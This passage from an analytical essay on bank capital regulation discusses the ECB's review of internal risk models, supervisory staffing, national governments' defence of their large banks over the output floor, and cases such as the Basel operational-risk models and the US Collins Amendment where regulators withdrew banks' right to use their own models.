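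Each investigation took about 30 weeks on average, including 14 weeks on site. Inspectors interviewed staff, tested the models and wrote a report. Experts, generally from a different national authority, then checked the report so that similar faults would lead to similar findings. The ECB also compared reports across banks, which sometimes revealed faults that the original team had missed.

Some of the errors were easy to spot once inspectors had the data. The ECB illustrates one with a hypothetical bank whose borrowers increase from 500 to 2,400 over seven years, while its yearly default rate falls from 5% to 2.3%. The rules require the bank to average the seven yearly rates, which gives 3.1%. In several investigations, inspectors found that banks had instead pooled the years and divided all defaults by all borrowers. For the hypothetical bank, this gives only 2.7%, because the later years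 have more borrowers and lower default rates, and pooling gives them more weight.

The ECB reported that about 30% of the review's more than 5,800 findings were of high severity. Some findings arose from unclear requirements or from differences in how national supervisors had interpreted them, so the total overstates how often banks had knowingly broken clear rules. But the review also added about €275 billion to banks' risk-weighted assets (RWA), which would not have happened if the supervisor had simply accepted what the banks told it.

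The ECB also penalised weak market-risk models without working out how much each fault understated the capital a bank needed. It counted the faults that 30 banks had not yet fixed, weighted them by severity and used the result to set an addition to each bank's value-at-risk multiplier. The addition averaged 0.63, on top of the basic multiplier of three. Because the ECB applied the same method to every bank, the multiplier fell at eight banks whose previous additions had been higher.

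The review still left supervisors dependent on banks in some respects. The ECB tended to order changes where the law prescribed a calculation, but where banks were free to design their own method, it more often told them to document, analyse or justify what they had done. Inspectors may have had no better method to propose. These requirements also made banks defend their models again, much as applicants would have to.

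The supervisors' clearest weakness was a shortage of staff. The ECB acknowledges that even before its Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM), European supervisors had too few people to inspect all the models and model changes that banks wanted approved. For the review, they hired staff, moved inspectors from other work and relied heavily on consultants. An average team inspecting models for retail and small-business lending had 4.9 supervisors and 3.9 outsiders. Outsiders did a larger share of the work on computer systems and data quality.

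Consultancies also want work from banks, so the ECB required them to keep their teams separate and to observe a cooling-off period before taking related assignments. The review made supervisors less dependent on the banks by making them more dependent on consultants. It was also temporary, and its findings created more work because banks had to change their models and ask supervisors to approve the changes.

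### Correcting models and questioning them

A supervisor can be strict with banks and still share their belief in modelling. The ECB wrote that its decisions after the Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM) were "not intended to reduce or discourage the use of internal models". It wanted to bring the models into line with the law and restore confidence in them. The review therefore tested whether each model met the rules and did not consider whether the rules should allow banks to use models at all.

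This is weak evidence that the ECB had adopted the banks' ideas. EU law requires it to permit models that meet the legal conditions, and only legislators can abolish the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. The ECB also limited modelling where it doubted that banks had enough evidence, for example by setting minimum values for loss given default (LGD) on loans that seldom default. A supervisor wholly committed to modelling would have kept asking banks for better estimates.

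In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak argues more generally that regulators can adopt an industry's worldview without bribes or the promise of a job, because they identify with the people they regulate, look up to them or mix with them socially. One of his examples is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which let large investment banks use internal models to calculate their capital. The SEC gained new powers to oversee the banks in exchange, but left them "essentially unused".

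This example fits Kwak's theory, since an agency that trusts banks' judgement will see little need to check it. A shortage of staff could also explain it, as could a belief in light regulation that officials held before they met any bankers. Separating these explanations would require knowing whether SEC officials doubted the models but lacked the means to investigate them. TRIM suggests that staffing matters, because once European supervisors had enough people to look, they found thousands of faults in models that they or their predecessors had allowed.

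### Haldane's case against complexity

Some officials did question the banks' way of thinking. In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, and his colleague Vasileios Madouros argued that regulators had made a mistake by trying to match the complexity of banking with complex rules. They wrote that the Basel regime had become "if not self-regulating, then self-calibrating" once it accepted banks' models.

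The 1988 Basel accord had five risk weights, and a bank could calculate its capital ratio with pen and paper. By 2012 a large bank needed several million calculations. It might estimate thousands of default probabilities and loss rates given default from 20 to 30 years of data, which Haldane and Madouros considered barely long enough to cover one cycle of crises. A model with many parameters and little data can fit the past well but predict badly, because some of the patterns it fits are accidents that won't recur.

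Haldane and Madouros tested whether risk weights had helped to identify weak banks. They studied about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later failed or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted capital ratios of these 37 banks were not significantly different from those of the survivors. But the 37 banks had leverage ratios, which ignore risk weights, that were lower by a statistically significant 1.2 percentage points on average.

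But in Haldane and Madouros's sample of about 8,500 mostly small US banks, the risk-weighted ratio helped to predict which banks failed, and the leverage ratio was not a significant predictor. They suggest that risk weights may work better for simple banks. They also note that US banks already had to meet a leverage requirement, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets. A regulator that relied only on a simple rule could expect banks to exploit it in the same way.

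To separate these explanations, they compared models of bank failure that used different numbers of indicators. They estimated each model on a random sample of the US banks and used it to predict failures among the rest. With samples of 100 banks, a model with five indicators did worse than assuming that every bank had the same risk of failure. With samples of 1,000, it beat that assumption but still did worse than a model that used only the bank's liquid assets.

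These tests are evidence against detailed risk-weighting in general, but they provide little evidence about whether banks' own estimates improve on weights set by regulators. Banks had barely begun to use IRB before the crisis, so the ratios of the 100 large banks mostly reflected regulators' weights.

If Haldane and Madouros are right, however, supervisors need not match the banks' expertise, because much of it adds little to predicting failure. Hiring more supervisors would not be enough. Britain had one financial regulator for every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980 and one for every 300 in 2011, yet its regulators did not foresee the crisis. The policy lessons in *The dog and the frisbee*, the Bank of England's summary of the speech, include a more sceptical view of internal models and simpler standardised approaches that use broad asset classes.

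Haldane's example counts against the strongest claims about intellectual capture, because he publicly rejected the ideas behind model-based regulation while he was a senior central bank official. Regulators later adopted part of his programme by adding a leverage requirement and the output floor, but they kept the models.

### The reforms of March 2026

Banks' requests prompted more than 90% of the ECB's 74 on-site model investigations in 2025. Banks had reason to dislike the approval process because, as Koranyi reported for Reuters, it could delay capital savings and force them to run old and new models in parallel.

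Under the faster procedure the ECB announced on 30 March 2026, the bank's internal control function now provides an assurance first for most material changes, and any inspection comes later. The ECB can still require an inspection beforehand in sensitive cases.

The 98% floor on risk weights limits what a bank can gain from a new model before an inspection. Suppose a bank has a portfolio with risk-weighted assets of €10 billion and a new model that would reduce the figure to €8 billion. Until the inspection, the bank has to use €9.8 billion. With an 8% capital requirement, it saves €16 million of capital instead of €160 million. If a bank extends a model to new loans, the ECB allows no reduction at all before an inspection.

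This floor is a sensible safeguard because it puts most of the burden of a delay on the bank. A bank gains little by vouching for an overly optimistic model if it cannot use most of the saving. But the floor is based on the old model's result, which may also have been wrong. If the portfolio's RWA should have been €12 billion, a new model that still gives €10 billion passes without any adjustment.

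On the same day, the European Banking Authority (EBA) proposed in its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) that many changes should no longer need approval. The law already allows banks to make other changes without approval if they report them, some at least two months ahead and others afterwards. The European Commission has to endorse the standard before it can apply.

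| Change to an approved model | Existing rule | EBA's draft, if the change stays below the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental redesign, such as replacing a simple regression with a neural network | Approval | Approval |
| Adding or removing a risk factor, with limited effect on how the model ranks loans | Approval | Notice two months ahead |
| Making the bank's validation tests more lenient | Approval | Notice two months ahead |
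| Making the validation tests stricter | Approval | Notice afterwards |
| Changing how the bank assigns loans to exposure classes | Approval | Notice afterwards |

Any change still needs approval if it reduces the bank's total credit risk-weighted assets (RWA) by at least 1.5%, or the RWA covered by the rating system by at least 15%. Suppose one rating system covers €10 billion of a bank's €100 billion of credit RWA. A change that cuts the €10 billion to €8.6 billion falls just below both thresholds, because it reduces the system's RWA by 14% and the total by 1.4%. At an 8% capital requirement, the bank would need €112 million less capital, and it would not need approval unless the change was fundamental.

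The EBA tells banks to group related changes to one rating system so that they cannot avoid the thresholds by splitting a change. If one change affects several systems, though, the bank tests each system separately. A change that lowered total RWA by 1% through each of five systems could therefore stay under the 1.5% threshold even though it lowered RWA by 5% overall. Banks would also define for themselves when a change alters their ranking of borrowers enough to count as fundamental. The supervisor would still have two months to challenge the classification of changes that banks notify in advance.

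### Trust in the models or a shortage of supervisors

The ECB attributes its new procedure to better models. It says that confidence has grown since TRIM and the EBA's separate repair programme, and that banks' control functions have improved. The EBA justifies its narrower definition partly by the output floor, which limits the damage a bad model can do. On this view, supervisors no longer need to inspect every material change and can choose what to inspect, such as models whose results differ sharply from other banks'.

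The other reading is that supervisors are delegating work because they cannot do it all. The EBA says that the number of material changes, along with the approval process the authorities had set up, has "strained supervisory resources" and left authorities less able to investigate their own concerns. The procedure now relies on banks' internal control functions, which were a weak point during TRIM. In a review of how 55 banks governed their credit-risk models, 14 of the 45 formal findings concerned internal validation, more than any other subject. Some banks' validators were not properly independent.

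Both explanations are probably true, but the shortage of inspectors explains more. Better models make it safer to let banks vouch for changes, but a supervisor with plenty of inspectors would have less reason to let them do so before an inspection. The shortage predates TRIM, so it is not a temporary result of the repairs. The Veblen Institute, a French think tank, would direct simplification elsewhere. In its response to the Commission's consultation on bank competitiveness, it traces complexity partly to the models that banks use to lower their capital requirements. The March reforms simplify the approval of models but leave the models as complex as before.

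The effect on entrenchment depends on how the ECB uses the time it saves. If inspectors start more investigations on their own initiative, they will learn more about the worst models and find it easier to justify withdrawing them. If they mostly inspect new models so that banks can escape the 98% floor, inspections will still follow banks' requests, and supervisors will know less about the models they have not inspected.

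## Governments' protection of their own large banks

Even a supervisor with plenty of inspectors may go easy on a bank that is a national champion, a firm whose success its home government treats as a national interest. Large banks compete across borders, and few governments want to be the only one to tighten the rules on a bank that employs thousands of people and lends to much of the country's industry.

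### How champion politics differs from lobbying

In ordinary lobbying, a firm or its trade association asks an authority for something, and the authority decides. In January 2026, for example, the German banking association Bankenverband asked the European Commission to extend the temporary exceptions to the Basel III rules as a "quick fix", warning that borrowing would otherwise become more expensive.

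When a country treats a large bank as a national champion, the government or the national supervisor argues on the bank's behalf. Governments negotiate EU law, and central banks and supervisors sit on the Basel Committee, so they can do much more for a bank than its lobbyists can.

Champion politics differs from regulatory capture because officials may sincerely believe that helping the bank serves the public, and voters may agree. The two can look the same from outside. One useful check is whether an authority keeps its position when a rule would benefit foreign banks more than its own.

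### Why a country finds it hard to be strict alone

Suppose two banks from different countries compete to lend a company €1 million. One bank's supervisor accepts a risk weight of 50%, while the other's requires 70%. With an 8% capital requirement, the first bank needs €40,000 of capital for the loan and the second needs €56,000. If each euro of capital costs five cents a year more than borrowed money, the second bank has to charge €800 a year more, or 0.08% of the loan, to earn the same profit. Even for that small difference, a large company with several banks to choose from may well take the cheaper offer.

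The stricter country's government cannot make the other country's supervisor raise its risk weights, but it can press its own supervisor to lower them, and it can usually cite a foreign example. GlobalCapital's *P&M Notebook* (2017) reported that Swedish banks averaged a 6% risk weight on mortgages, while Bank of Ireland had just raised its own from 26% to 34%. On €1 million of mortgages, an 8% capital requirement would come to €4,800 at the Swedish average and €27,200 at Bank of Ireland's new risk weight. Much of that gap may have been justified, because Irish mortgages did far worse after 2008, but a politician can quote the two percentages without mentioning that.

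The most prominent example is now the United States, which once insisted on the output floor but no longer plans to adopt it. *Europe's next chore* says this reversal leaves the EU with difficult decisions. Arnal and Lannoo reply that American banks would also lose most of the models the floor is meant to restrain, so the US plan is no precedent for a country that wants to keep the models and weaken the floor.

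The right to use internal models is harder to remove than it was to withhold because the Basel Committee works by consensus. In the 1990s a determined member could in principle have blocked the use of models, but once the Committee had allowed them, a determined member could block their removal instead. Any country can still be stricter than the Basel minimum, but it then has to accept a disadvantage to its own banks. If other countries permit models, that disadvantage is the same whether a country refuses to allow them or later withdraws them, so competition between countries does not entrench the right by itself.

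### What changed when the ECB replaced national supervisors

If national authorities protect their large banks, those banks should face stricter treatment when a supranational authority takes over. In November 2014 the ECB became the supervisor of about 130 large euro-area banks, mostly those with more than €30 billion in assets. National authorities continued to supervise the smaller banks, and the same capital rules applied to both groups.

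Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, studied the move to ECB supervision in Germany using the Bundesbank's loan register for 2008 to 2017. They classed 29 of the 43 German banks that used the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach as moving to the ECB and 14 as staying with the German authorities. They then looked at companies that borrowed from at least one bank in each group. If a company became riskier, its banks in both groups should have raised their risk estimates. If only those under the ECB did, the new supervisor is a likely reason.

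| Same borrower, large banks compared with smaller ones | Risk weight | Probability of default (PD) | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change (2012–2014) | 8.2 points lower | 2.2% lower | 0.6 points higher |
| Relative change at the large banks under the ECB | Up 7.1 points | Up 4.1% | No significant change |
| After the change (2015–2017) | About the same | About the same | About the same |

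Under German supervision, the large banks reported lower risk than smaller banks did for the same companies, but lost more on the loans. The difference in reported risk disappeared after the ECB took over supervision.

The large banks' average risk weight had been 46.8%. At that average, an increase of 7.1 points raises the capital requirement on a €1 million loan from €37,440 to €43,120, or about 15%. The 4.1% increase in PD is relative, so a PD of 1% would become 1.04%. That is too small to explain the whole rise in risk weights, so Haselmann and colleagues suspect that large banks had also underreported other inputs, such as loss given default.

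The loss rates are harder to interpret because the estimate of no significant change covers loans that already existed when the ECB took over, while the comparison for 2015–2017 may also reflect new lending on different terms. But safer lending would normally lower a bank's risk weights, so it cannot easily explain why the weights rose.

Other differences between large and small banks might have caused the change, so Haselmann and colleagues repeated the test on banks with less than €50 billion of assets. They still found an increase under the ECB, as they did when they left out the seven largest German banks. They found no increase when they looked only at banks below €30 billion and divided them at an arbitrary cutoff of €15 billion.

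Haselmann and colleagues used the ECB's staffing to test more directly whether supervisors' nationality mattered. A joint team of ECB and national staff supervises each large bank, and the team's coordinator cannot come from the bank's home country. Because the ECB was short of staff at first, German officials filled most places on the teams for its smaller and simpler banks. When Haselmann and colleagues excluded those banks, the relative increase in risk weights grew to 8.4 points and the increase in PDs to 8.3%.

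Another comparison covered German banks of similar size and complexity under ECB supervision. A bank with a subsidiary in France, for example, has French officials on its supervisory team, while a bank with a subsidiary in the United States has no American ones. Banks with more foreign supervisors reported risk weights about 2.2 points higher. But the share of German supervisors differed by only about 3%, which seems a very small difference to produce such an effect. Banks that expand within the euro area may also differ in other ways from banks that expand elsewhere.

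Evidence from other countries supports this. Across the euro area, Haselmann and colleagues found that risk-weighted assets rose by about 3.2% of total assets at banks whose supervisory teams were most international, relative to banks with mostly national teams. *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking* uses data from 15 European credit registers and finds that supranational supervision reduced lending to firms with high credit risk and increased it to firms without overdue loans.

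### Why supervisors had been lenient

These results strongly suggest that German supervisors had been more lenient than the ECB towards large banks. Their motive is much less clear. Haselmann and colleagues tested two possible motives. Supervisors acting in their own interest, for instance in hope of jobs in banking, should favour large banks, which have more to offer. Supervisors worried about the local economy should favour troubled banks, whose failure would hurt it. Before 2014, large banks reported lower risk weights than small banks for the same borrowers, but banks with high losses did not report lower weights than banks with low losses. Haselmann and colleagues conclude that the supervisors were acting in their own interest.

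That conclusion goes further than the test allows. A government that wants its biggest banks to do well abroad would also favour large banks, whether or not they were in trouble. So would a supervisor who lacked the expertise to argue with a large bank's modellers. The study cannot distinguish these explanations from each other or from capture. It also compares German banks only with one another, so it does not show whether German supervisors were more lenient than those in other countries.

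National supervisors may also have known their banks better than the ECB did. Haselmann and colleagues measured how well the banks' models ranked borrowers by risk, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.58 at the banks that stayed with the German authorities. It fell from 0.63 to 0.61 at the larger banks under the ECB, mainly because their models became worse at ranking the safer loans. The ECB thus removed a bias but may have lost some information, and a government could in good faith cite that possible loss as a reason to keep supervision national.

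After the ECB's arrival, the large banks faced stricter supervision than their smaller competitors, and as a result they reduced their lending to the same companies by about 10% relative to the smaller banks. The higher risk weights alone should not have had such a large effect. If each extra euro of capital costs five cents a year, they would add less than €300 to the annual cost of an average €1 million loan. The banks may have been short of capital, or other parts of the ECB's supervision may have made them more cautious.

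Smaller banks took up much of the business, so total lending in Germany did not fall. But companies that had relied on the large banks did not replace all the credit they lost. They ended up with 8% to 10% less debt and 2.5% fewer employees than companies that had borrowed only from smaller banks. So there is some evidence for a minister's fear that strict supervision of the country's biggest banks will harm their customers.

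### National positions on the output floor

Germany provided the clearest case of an authority openly defending its banks' use of models. The Basel Committee had been discussing an output floor in public since December 2014. GlobalCapital reported that, shortly before Christmas 2016, the Bundesbank threatened to veto any output floor. The Committee then shelved its planned January announcement of the floor's level, and GlobalCapital said the threat was "perhaps" the reason. The opposition delayed the floor and may have weakened it, but the Committee agreed on 72.5% a year later.

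A veto in Basel also could not protect German banks from the ECB, which was starting its own review of internal models. GlobalCapital expected that review to have much the same effect as the floor while giving supervisors more discretion. Before inspectors had finished, Bank of Ireland raised its mortgage risk weight in anticipation of the review, reducing its ratio of highest-quality capital by 0.6 percentage points.

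Governments fought again over how to write the floor into EU law. France and Germany backed the "parallel stack", the weaker design that the Commission later passed over, while the EBA and the Netherlands supported the stricter single stack. Jörg Kukies, then Germany's deputy finance minister, defended the parallel stack as a pragmatic way to comply with Basel without significantly raising capital requirements, according to City AM's *Paris and Berlin look to dilute EU’s strict bank capital rules*. A French official said that France wanted to apply the Basel agreement strictly and add nothing to it. The EBA had already warned that the parallel stack would not comply, and *Parallel lines* reports that it called such reinterpretations a "circumvention" of the agreement.

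By 2026 the French supervisor, the Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution (ACPR), was the most prominent official critic of the floor. Wilkes reported that it pressed for permanent changes in October against Finnish and Dutch resistance. According to Alexander, one of its deputies cited the ECB's review and later model repairs as grounds for reform in December.

The ACPR had been more satisfied with the EU law two years earlier, when its *De Bâle III au paquet bancaire (CRR3/CRD6)* (2024) called the law a satisfactory balance and the end of a major cycle of reform. The paper explained that the long transition would let banks adapt their balance sheets and build up capital gradually. That is a reason to grant temporary relief, but not to make it permanent.

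The ECB finished its review in 2021, so the review cannot explain why the ACPR became less satisfied after 2024. Banks have repaired more models since then, which might explain the change. But American plans have also changed, and the ACPR's requests now resemble those of the French Banking Federation, which asked in May for permanent exceptions. This does not prove that the ACPR is protecting French banks, since a supervisor and a trade association can both believe that the standardised risk weights are too crude. Still, the ACPR presented the 2024 law in its article's subtitle as a guarantee of European "financial sovereignty", an unusual aim for a capital requirement.

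Spain, France and Italy made a broader case for their large banks in the joint paper seen by Agence Europe, complaining that national rules trap €225 billion of capital instruments in the banks' foreign subsidiaries. They also want the Commission to be able to adjust capital rules temporarily in defined areas without a full legislative process, as it has done for market risk. This would make it easier for the Commission to match another country's leniency quickly.

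Opponents of the floor have a harder task now than in 2016, when the Bundesbank only had to stop an agreement. The floor is now law, so its critics need a majority in the EU to change it, and countries that like the present rules can defend them by refusing to agree.

### Who shaped the Basel rules

Political scientists disagree about how much of this history to attribute to governments. Ranjit Lall's *From failure to failure* (2012) argues that large international banks captured the making of Basel II because they reached the regulators early, while the agenda was still open. Smaller banks and those in developing countries arrived too late to change much. On this account, the division between large banks and everyone else mattered more than nationality.

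David Howarth and Lucia Quaglia put more weight on differences between countries. Their 2013 paper *Banking on Stability* traces EU governments' disagreements over the capital rules that followed the financial crisis to the structure of their banking systems. In their account, a government's position depends on factors such as how its banks raise capital and how much its companies rely on bank loans.

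Lall's account may explain why regulators granted the right, since the Basel Committee first allowed internal models after the industry asked for them. Howarth and Quaglia's may explain the attempts to restrict it, when banks made much the same arguments everywhere but governments took opposing sides. If so, banks won the right together and then relied on their own governments to defend it.

### Governments that side against their banks

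Finland and the Netherlands are hard to explain if governments simply protect their banks. Finance Finland's *Basel III threatens to substantially raise banks’ capital requirements* argues that the rules most affect mortgages and company loans, which Nordic banks hold in large amounts. Finnish authorities could therefore justify asking for relief as easily as French ones. Yet the Finnish supervisor is resisting changes to the floor, and Olli Rehn, governor of the Bank of Finland, defends strong capital buffers, while the head of Finance Finland wants lower requirements.

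The Dutch government also wants its banks to be more competitive, but by other means. *Proposals by the Netherlands to simplify the banking regulatory and supervisory framework*, from the Dutch Ministry of Finance and De Nederlandsche Bank, lists nine main proposals, such as less reporting and freer movement of capital within cross-border groups. None would loosen the output floor, and commitment to international standards is one of the paper's guiding principles.

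Dutch officials have not always been so strict. De Nederlandsche Bank, the country's central bank, resisted Basel proposals that would have hit Dutch banks particularly hard, according to GlobalCapital's *Dutch central bank fighting against Basel over capital rules*. Smaller countries may be cautious because a very large bank is a greater danger to them. France could rescue a failing bank more easily than Finland could rescue one of the same size.

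Some governments have even demanded more than Basel requires. National governments pushed to extend the capital floor to each bank within a group, according to *EU lawmakers’ demand for local capital floors alarms banks*. One banker complained that this would limit how a group could distribute its capital. *Smaller EU nations stare down giants in capital floor standoff* describes a dispute between small and large countries over the floor.

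These governments were still pursuing national interests. A country whose banks mostly belong to foreign groups has depositors to protect but no large banking group of its own. Governments are therefore most likely to defend internal models when large banking groups are based in their countries.

Governments may struggle to decide what to defend when their own banks disagree. *Europe's banks can't agree on how to fix the output floor* describes a "seemingly intractable dispute" among Europe's largest banks. A government cannot satisfy all its banks if some have large trading businesses and others mainly make loans. Banks without models also have a reason to object to weakening the floor, since it narrows the advantage of competitors that have them.

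A government can probably speak for its banks more easily when a few dominate the sector. Haselmann and colleagues report that three large banks dominate French banking and that 92% of the country's bank assets came under ECB supervision, compared with 67% in Germany, where small savings and cooperative banks hold a large share. This fits France's prominence in 2026, but it does not explain why the Bundesbank fought so hard ten years earlier.

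### The case for treating bank-financed economies differently

European officials can sincerely argue, without favouring any bank, that the same international rule can have a larger effect on investment in Europe than in the United States, even if regulators in both places apply it faithfully. Banks provide more than 60% of French companies' financing, according to the ACPR. A higher capital requirement for bank loans does less damage where companies can easily sell bonds instead.

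Dependence on banks is also a reason to make them safer, because companies with no other source of credit suffer most when banks fail. European banks have been able to build up capital under higher requirements. The ACPR notes that their average ratio of highest-quality capital rose from 8.5% in 2009 to 16% in mid-2023, and it considers the reforms good for the economy overall. Arnal and Lannoo suspect that much of the complaint is "less about lending capacity" than about losing capital savings that some banks had come to treat as permanent.

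The relief a government asks for gives some indication of its motive. If it is worried about loans to unrated companies, the obvious request is for more accurate standardised risk weights for those companies, which would help every bank that lends to them. The present exceptions lower only the output floor, so they benefit only banks that use internal models. The French Banking Federation puts permanent exceptions first and mentions revising the risk weights as a possible addition. A government with the same priorities would be helping its largest banks before it helped small companies.

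## Cases in which a self-assessment right was withdrawn

European governments have helped slow the retreat from internal models, but authorities elsewhere have sometimes withdrawn a self-assessment right entirely. The Basel Committee abolished banks' own models of operational risk. Congress had already prevented US banks from using credit-risk models to reduce the capital they must hold, and US regulators are now close to abolishing those models. The US aviation regulator barred Boeing from certifying its own finished aircraft for several years. In each case, at least one of the four mechanisms was weak.

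### Operational-risk models

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Examples include a rogue trader, a fire in a data centre and a fine for mis-selling. Basel II introduced a capital charge for it in 2004 and offered three ways to calculate it. Under the simplest, a bank held capital equal to 15% of its average gross income. The second applied rates of 12% to 18%, depending on the line of business. The third, the advanced measurement approach (AMA), let a bank use its own model if its supervisor approved.

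The AMA gave banks more freedom than the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, in which the final calculation uses the Basel Committee's formulas. An AMA bank designed the whole calculation. It had to draw on its own past losses, other banks' losses, experts' scenarios of rare disasters, and indicators of how well it controlled its business. Its capital had to cover a year's losses with 99.9% probability, but the Committee let the bank choose the statistical method.

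Very few banks could have had enough data to estimate the annual loss they should expect to exceed once in 1,000 years. Suppose a bank records 100 losses a year of more than €20,000 each. The largest operational losses are so much bigger than the others that most of the total in a disastrous year will come from a single event. The bank therefore has to estimate a size that only one loss in 100,000 exceeds. The rules required at least five years of the bank's own data, and five years would give it 500 losses.

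The bank therefore has to extrapolate. Suppose one loss in every N exceeds €20,000 × N^0.9, a common pattern for rare, very large events. With N at 100,000, that threshold is about €630 million. But the bank has to estimate the exponent from its data, and even if its losses fit the pattern perfectly, 500 of them would determine the exponent only to within about 0.08 either way. An exponent of 0.82 gives €250 million, and 0.98 gives €1.6 billion. Two banks with identical risks could therefore produce estimates that differ sixfold, even if neither was trying to save capital.

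In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed withdrawing the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), which let banks use their own models to calculate their capital for operational risk. The Committee considered the AMA too complex and banks' models too different for their results to be compared. In December 2017 it adopted a formula based on the business indicator, a measure of a bank's income and business volume taken from its accounts. A bank must hold capital equal to 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that, so a bank with an indicator of €5 billion needs €720 million.

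The Committee then adjusts that figure for the bank's losses over the previous ten years. At this bank, average losses of €48 million a year would leave the requirement unchanged, and twice that amount would raise it by 24%. Any country may omit the adjustment for its banks, and the EU has done so. An EU bank with excellent controls therefore now needs as much capital for operational risk as a careless one with the same business indicator.

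That is a real loss of information. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* reports that Travis Hill, chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), doubts that a standardised formula can measure operational risk accurately. He still voted for the American version of the formula. The AMA did not measure the risk accurately, which weakens his doubt as an argument for the AMA.

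The same agreement abolished the AMA but left out most of the bans the Committee had proposed for credit-risk models. Capital for operational risk does not depend on any particular kind of loan, so no group of borrowers defended the AMA the way shipowners and property companies defended the credit models.

Many banks also had less to lose from the AMA's withdrawal. After the financial crisis, large fines and legal settlements entered their loss records and could keep the modelled requirement high for years, even if a bank had left the business that caused them. In the United States, the standardised calculation had no charge for operational risk, so the AMA could only add to a bank's requirement. The capital cliff was therefore small, and some banks could expect a lower requirement without the AMA. Supervisors also depended little on banks, since they can check the new formula against a bank's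 accounts.

Banks had sunk years of work into loss databases and models, but regulators still withdrew the AMA. The withdrawal may have been easier because the databases kept some of their value. It was slow even though it met no strong resistance. EU banks could use the AMA until the end of 2024, British banks can use it until the end of 2026, and the largest American banks still have to use it.

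### The Collins Amendment

In 2010 the US Congress responded to the financial crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 171, known as the Collins Amendment, forbids regulators to set any bank's minimum capital requirement below the "generally applicable" one. Most American banks used the standardised approach, so its result became a floor for banks that used their own models.

Regulators put this into effect in 2011 with what lawyers call a dual stack. The law firm Moore & Van Allen describes the result: the largest banks calculate their requirements both ways and must meet the more demanding one. For a bank with $10 billion of capital and standardised RWA of $100 billion, it works like this:

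| RWA according to the bank's models | Capital ratio using models | Standardised capital ratio | Ratio that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | 12.5% | 10% | 10% |
| $100 billion | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| $120 billion | 8.3% | 10% | 8.3% |

With a floor at 100% of the standardised figure, a bank gains nothing from a low estimate of its risk and can be hurt by a high one. The floor also removes the capital cliff, the jump in required capital when a bank loses the right to use its own estimates.

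The timing of the Collins Amendment's floor matters as much as its level. American regulators did not let any bank use credit-risk models for its official capital ratios until 2014, and before then banks ran the models in a trial alongside the older rules. Congress had therefore removed the benefit before any bank received it, so the amendment was closer to a refusal than to a withdrawal. It is good evidence that a floor can prevent entrenchment, but much weaker evidence that a floor could undo it.

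The withdrawal did not extend to market-risk models, because the generally applicable rules already included them. Large trading banks therefore used value-at-risk models in both capital calculations, and a lower estimate could still reduce the binding requirement.

### Tarullo's case for dropping IRB

Daniel Tarullo, who led the Federal Reserve's work on bank regulation after the crisis, proposed in *Rethinking the Aims of Prudential Regulation* (2014) that the United States discard IRB. He thought its designers had been wrong to aim for a modest fall in capital requirements, but his main objections would have applied even if they had aimed for higher requirements.

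He argued that banks' own risk weights are so complex and opaque that they create "manifold risks of gaming, mistake, and monitoring difficulty". Investors learn little about a bank from them. Because banks estimate the weights from a fairly short period of past data, the weights tend to allow too little for extreme losses and to make capital requirements fall in good times and rise in bad ones. IRB also measures each bank's risk separately, whereas after 2008 regulators wanted to know what would happen if many banks lost money on the same assets at once.

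Tarullo could point to a replacement that was already working. Over the previous five years the Federal Reserve had developed stress tests, in which it estimates how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession without relying on the bank's own loss estimates. It applies the same scenario to every bank and publishes the results. Given these tests, the capital floor set by the Collins Amendment and a stricter leverage requirement, he concluded that IRB had "little useful role to play". He still expected banks to model their risks for their own purposes.

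Money and Banking's *Bank capital requirements*, a response to the speech, expressed the same dissatisfaction, but its main concern was consistency, because different banks' models gave very different requirements for the same assets. Stress tests solve that problem by replacing the many models with the supervisor's own. They also make every bank depend on that one model, so a mistake in it affects them all. Banks can also complain about a supervisor's model, and the Federal Reserve has since proposed making its tests more transparent and less volatile.

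Tarullo wanted the other Basel countries to act at the same time as the United States, and expected this to be complicated. They did not, and for another twelve years American banks went on running models that could not lower their capital requirements. Entrenchment does not explain the delay well, since the banks had so little to defend. A right that is worth little to its holders may also do little visible harm, which gives regulators no urgent reason to rewrite their rules.

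### The US proposals of 2023 and 2026

In July 2023 the three US banking agencies proposed to replace credit-risk and operational-risk models with an "expanded risk-based approach", a more detailed set of standardised rules. Opposition from Congress, the banking industry and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors defeated it, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). A softer 2024 version did not become law either. The agencies formally rescinded the 2023 proposal in March 2026 and issued a new one (Debevoise, 2026).

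The table draws on comparisons by two other law firms, Simpson Thacher (2026) and Sullivan & Cromwell (*Bank Regulatory Capital*, 2026). The 2023 capital estimate comes from EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

| | July 2023 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-risk models | Removed | Removed |
| Operational-risk models | Removed | Removed |
| Market-risk models | Allowed for approved trading desks | Allowed for approved trading desks |
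| Banks that must use the new approach | Those with at least $100 billion of assets | The eight most systemically important, and others that are very large or very international |
| Effect of past operational losses | Could raise the requirement through a multiplier | No multiplier, but losses are still one of the formula's inputs |
| Estimated change in requirements for highest-quality capital | Up 16% | Down 4.8%, including changes to stress tests and to the surcharge on the largest banks |

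Both versions removed the same models and differed mainly in how much capital banks would need and which banks the rules would cover. National-champion politics was strong enough in the United States for banks and their allies to defeat a joint proposal from three agencies, but they fought mainly over the level of capital. Once the agencies combined the removal of the models with an overall reduction in required capital, the Federal Reserve's board approved the package six to one and the FDIC's board approved it unanimously. The one dissenter, Michael Barr, had led the 2023 proposal, so he was probably not defending the models.

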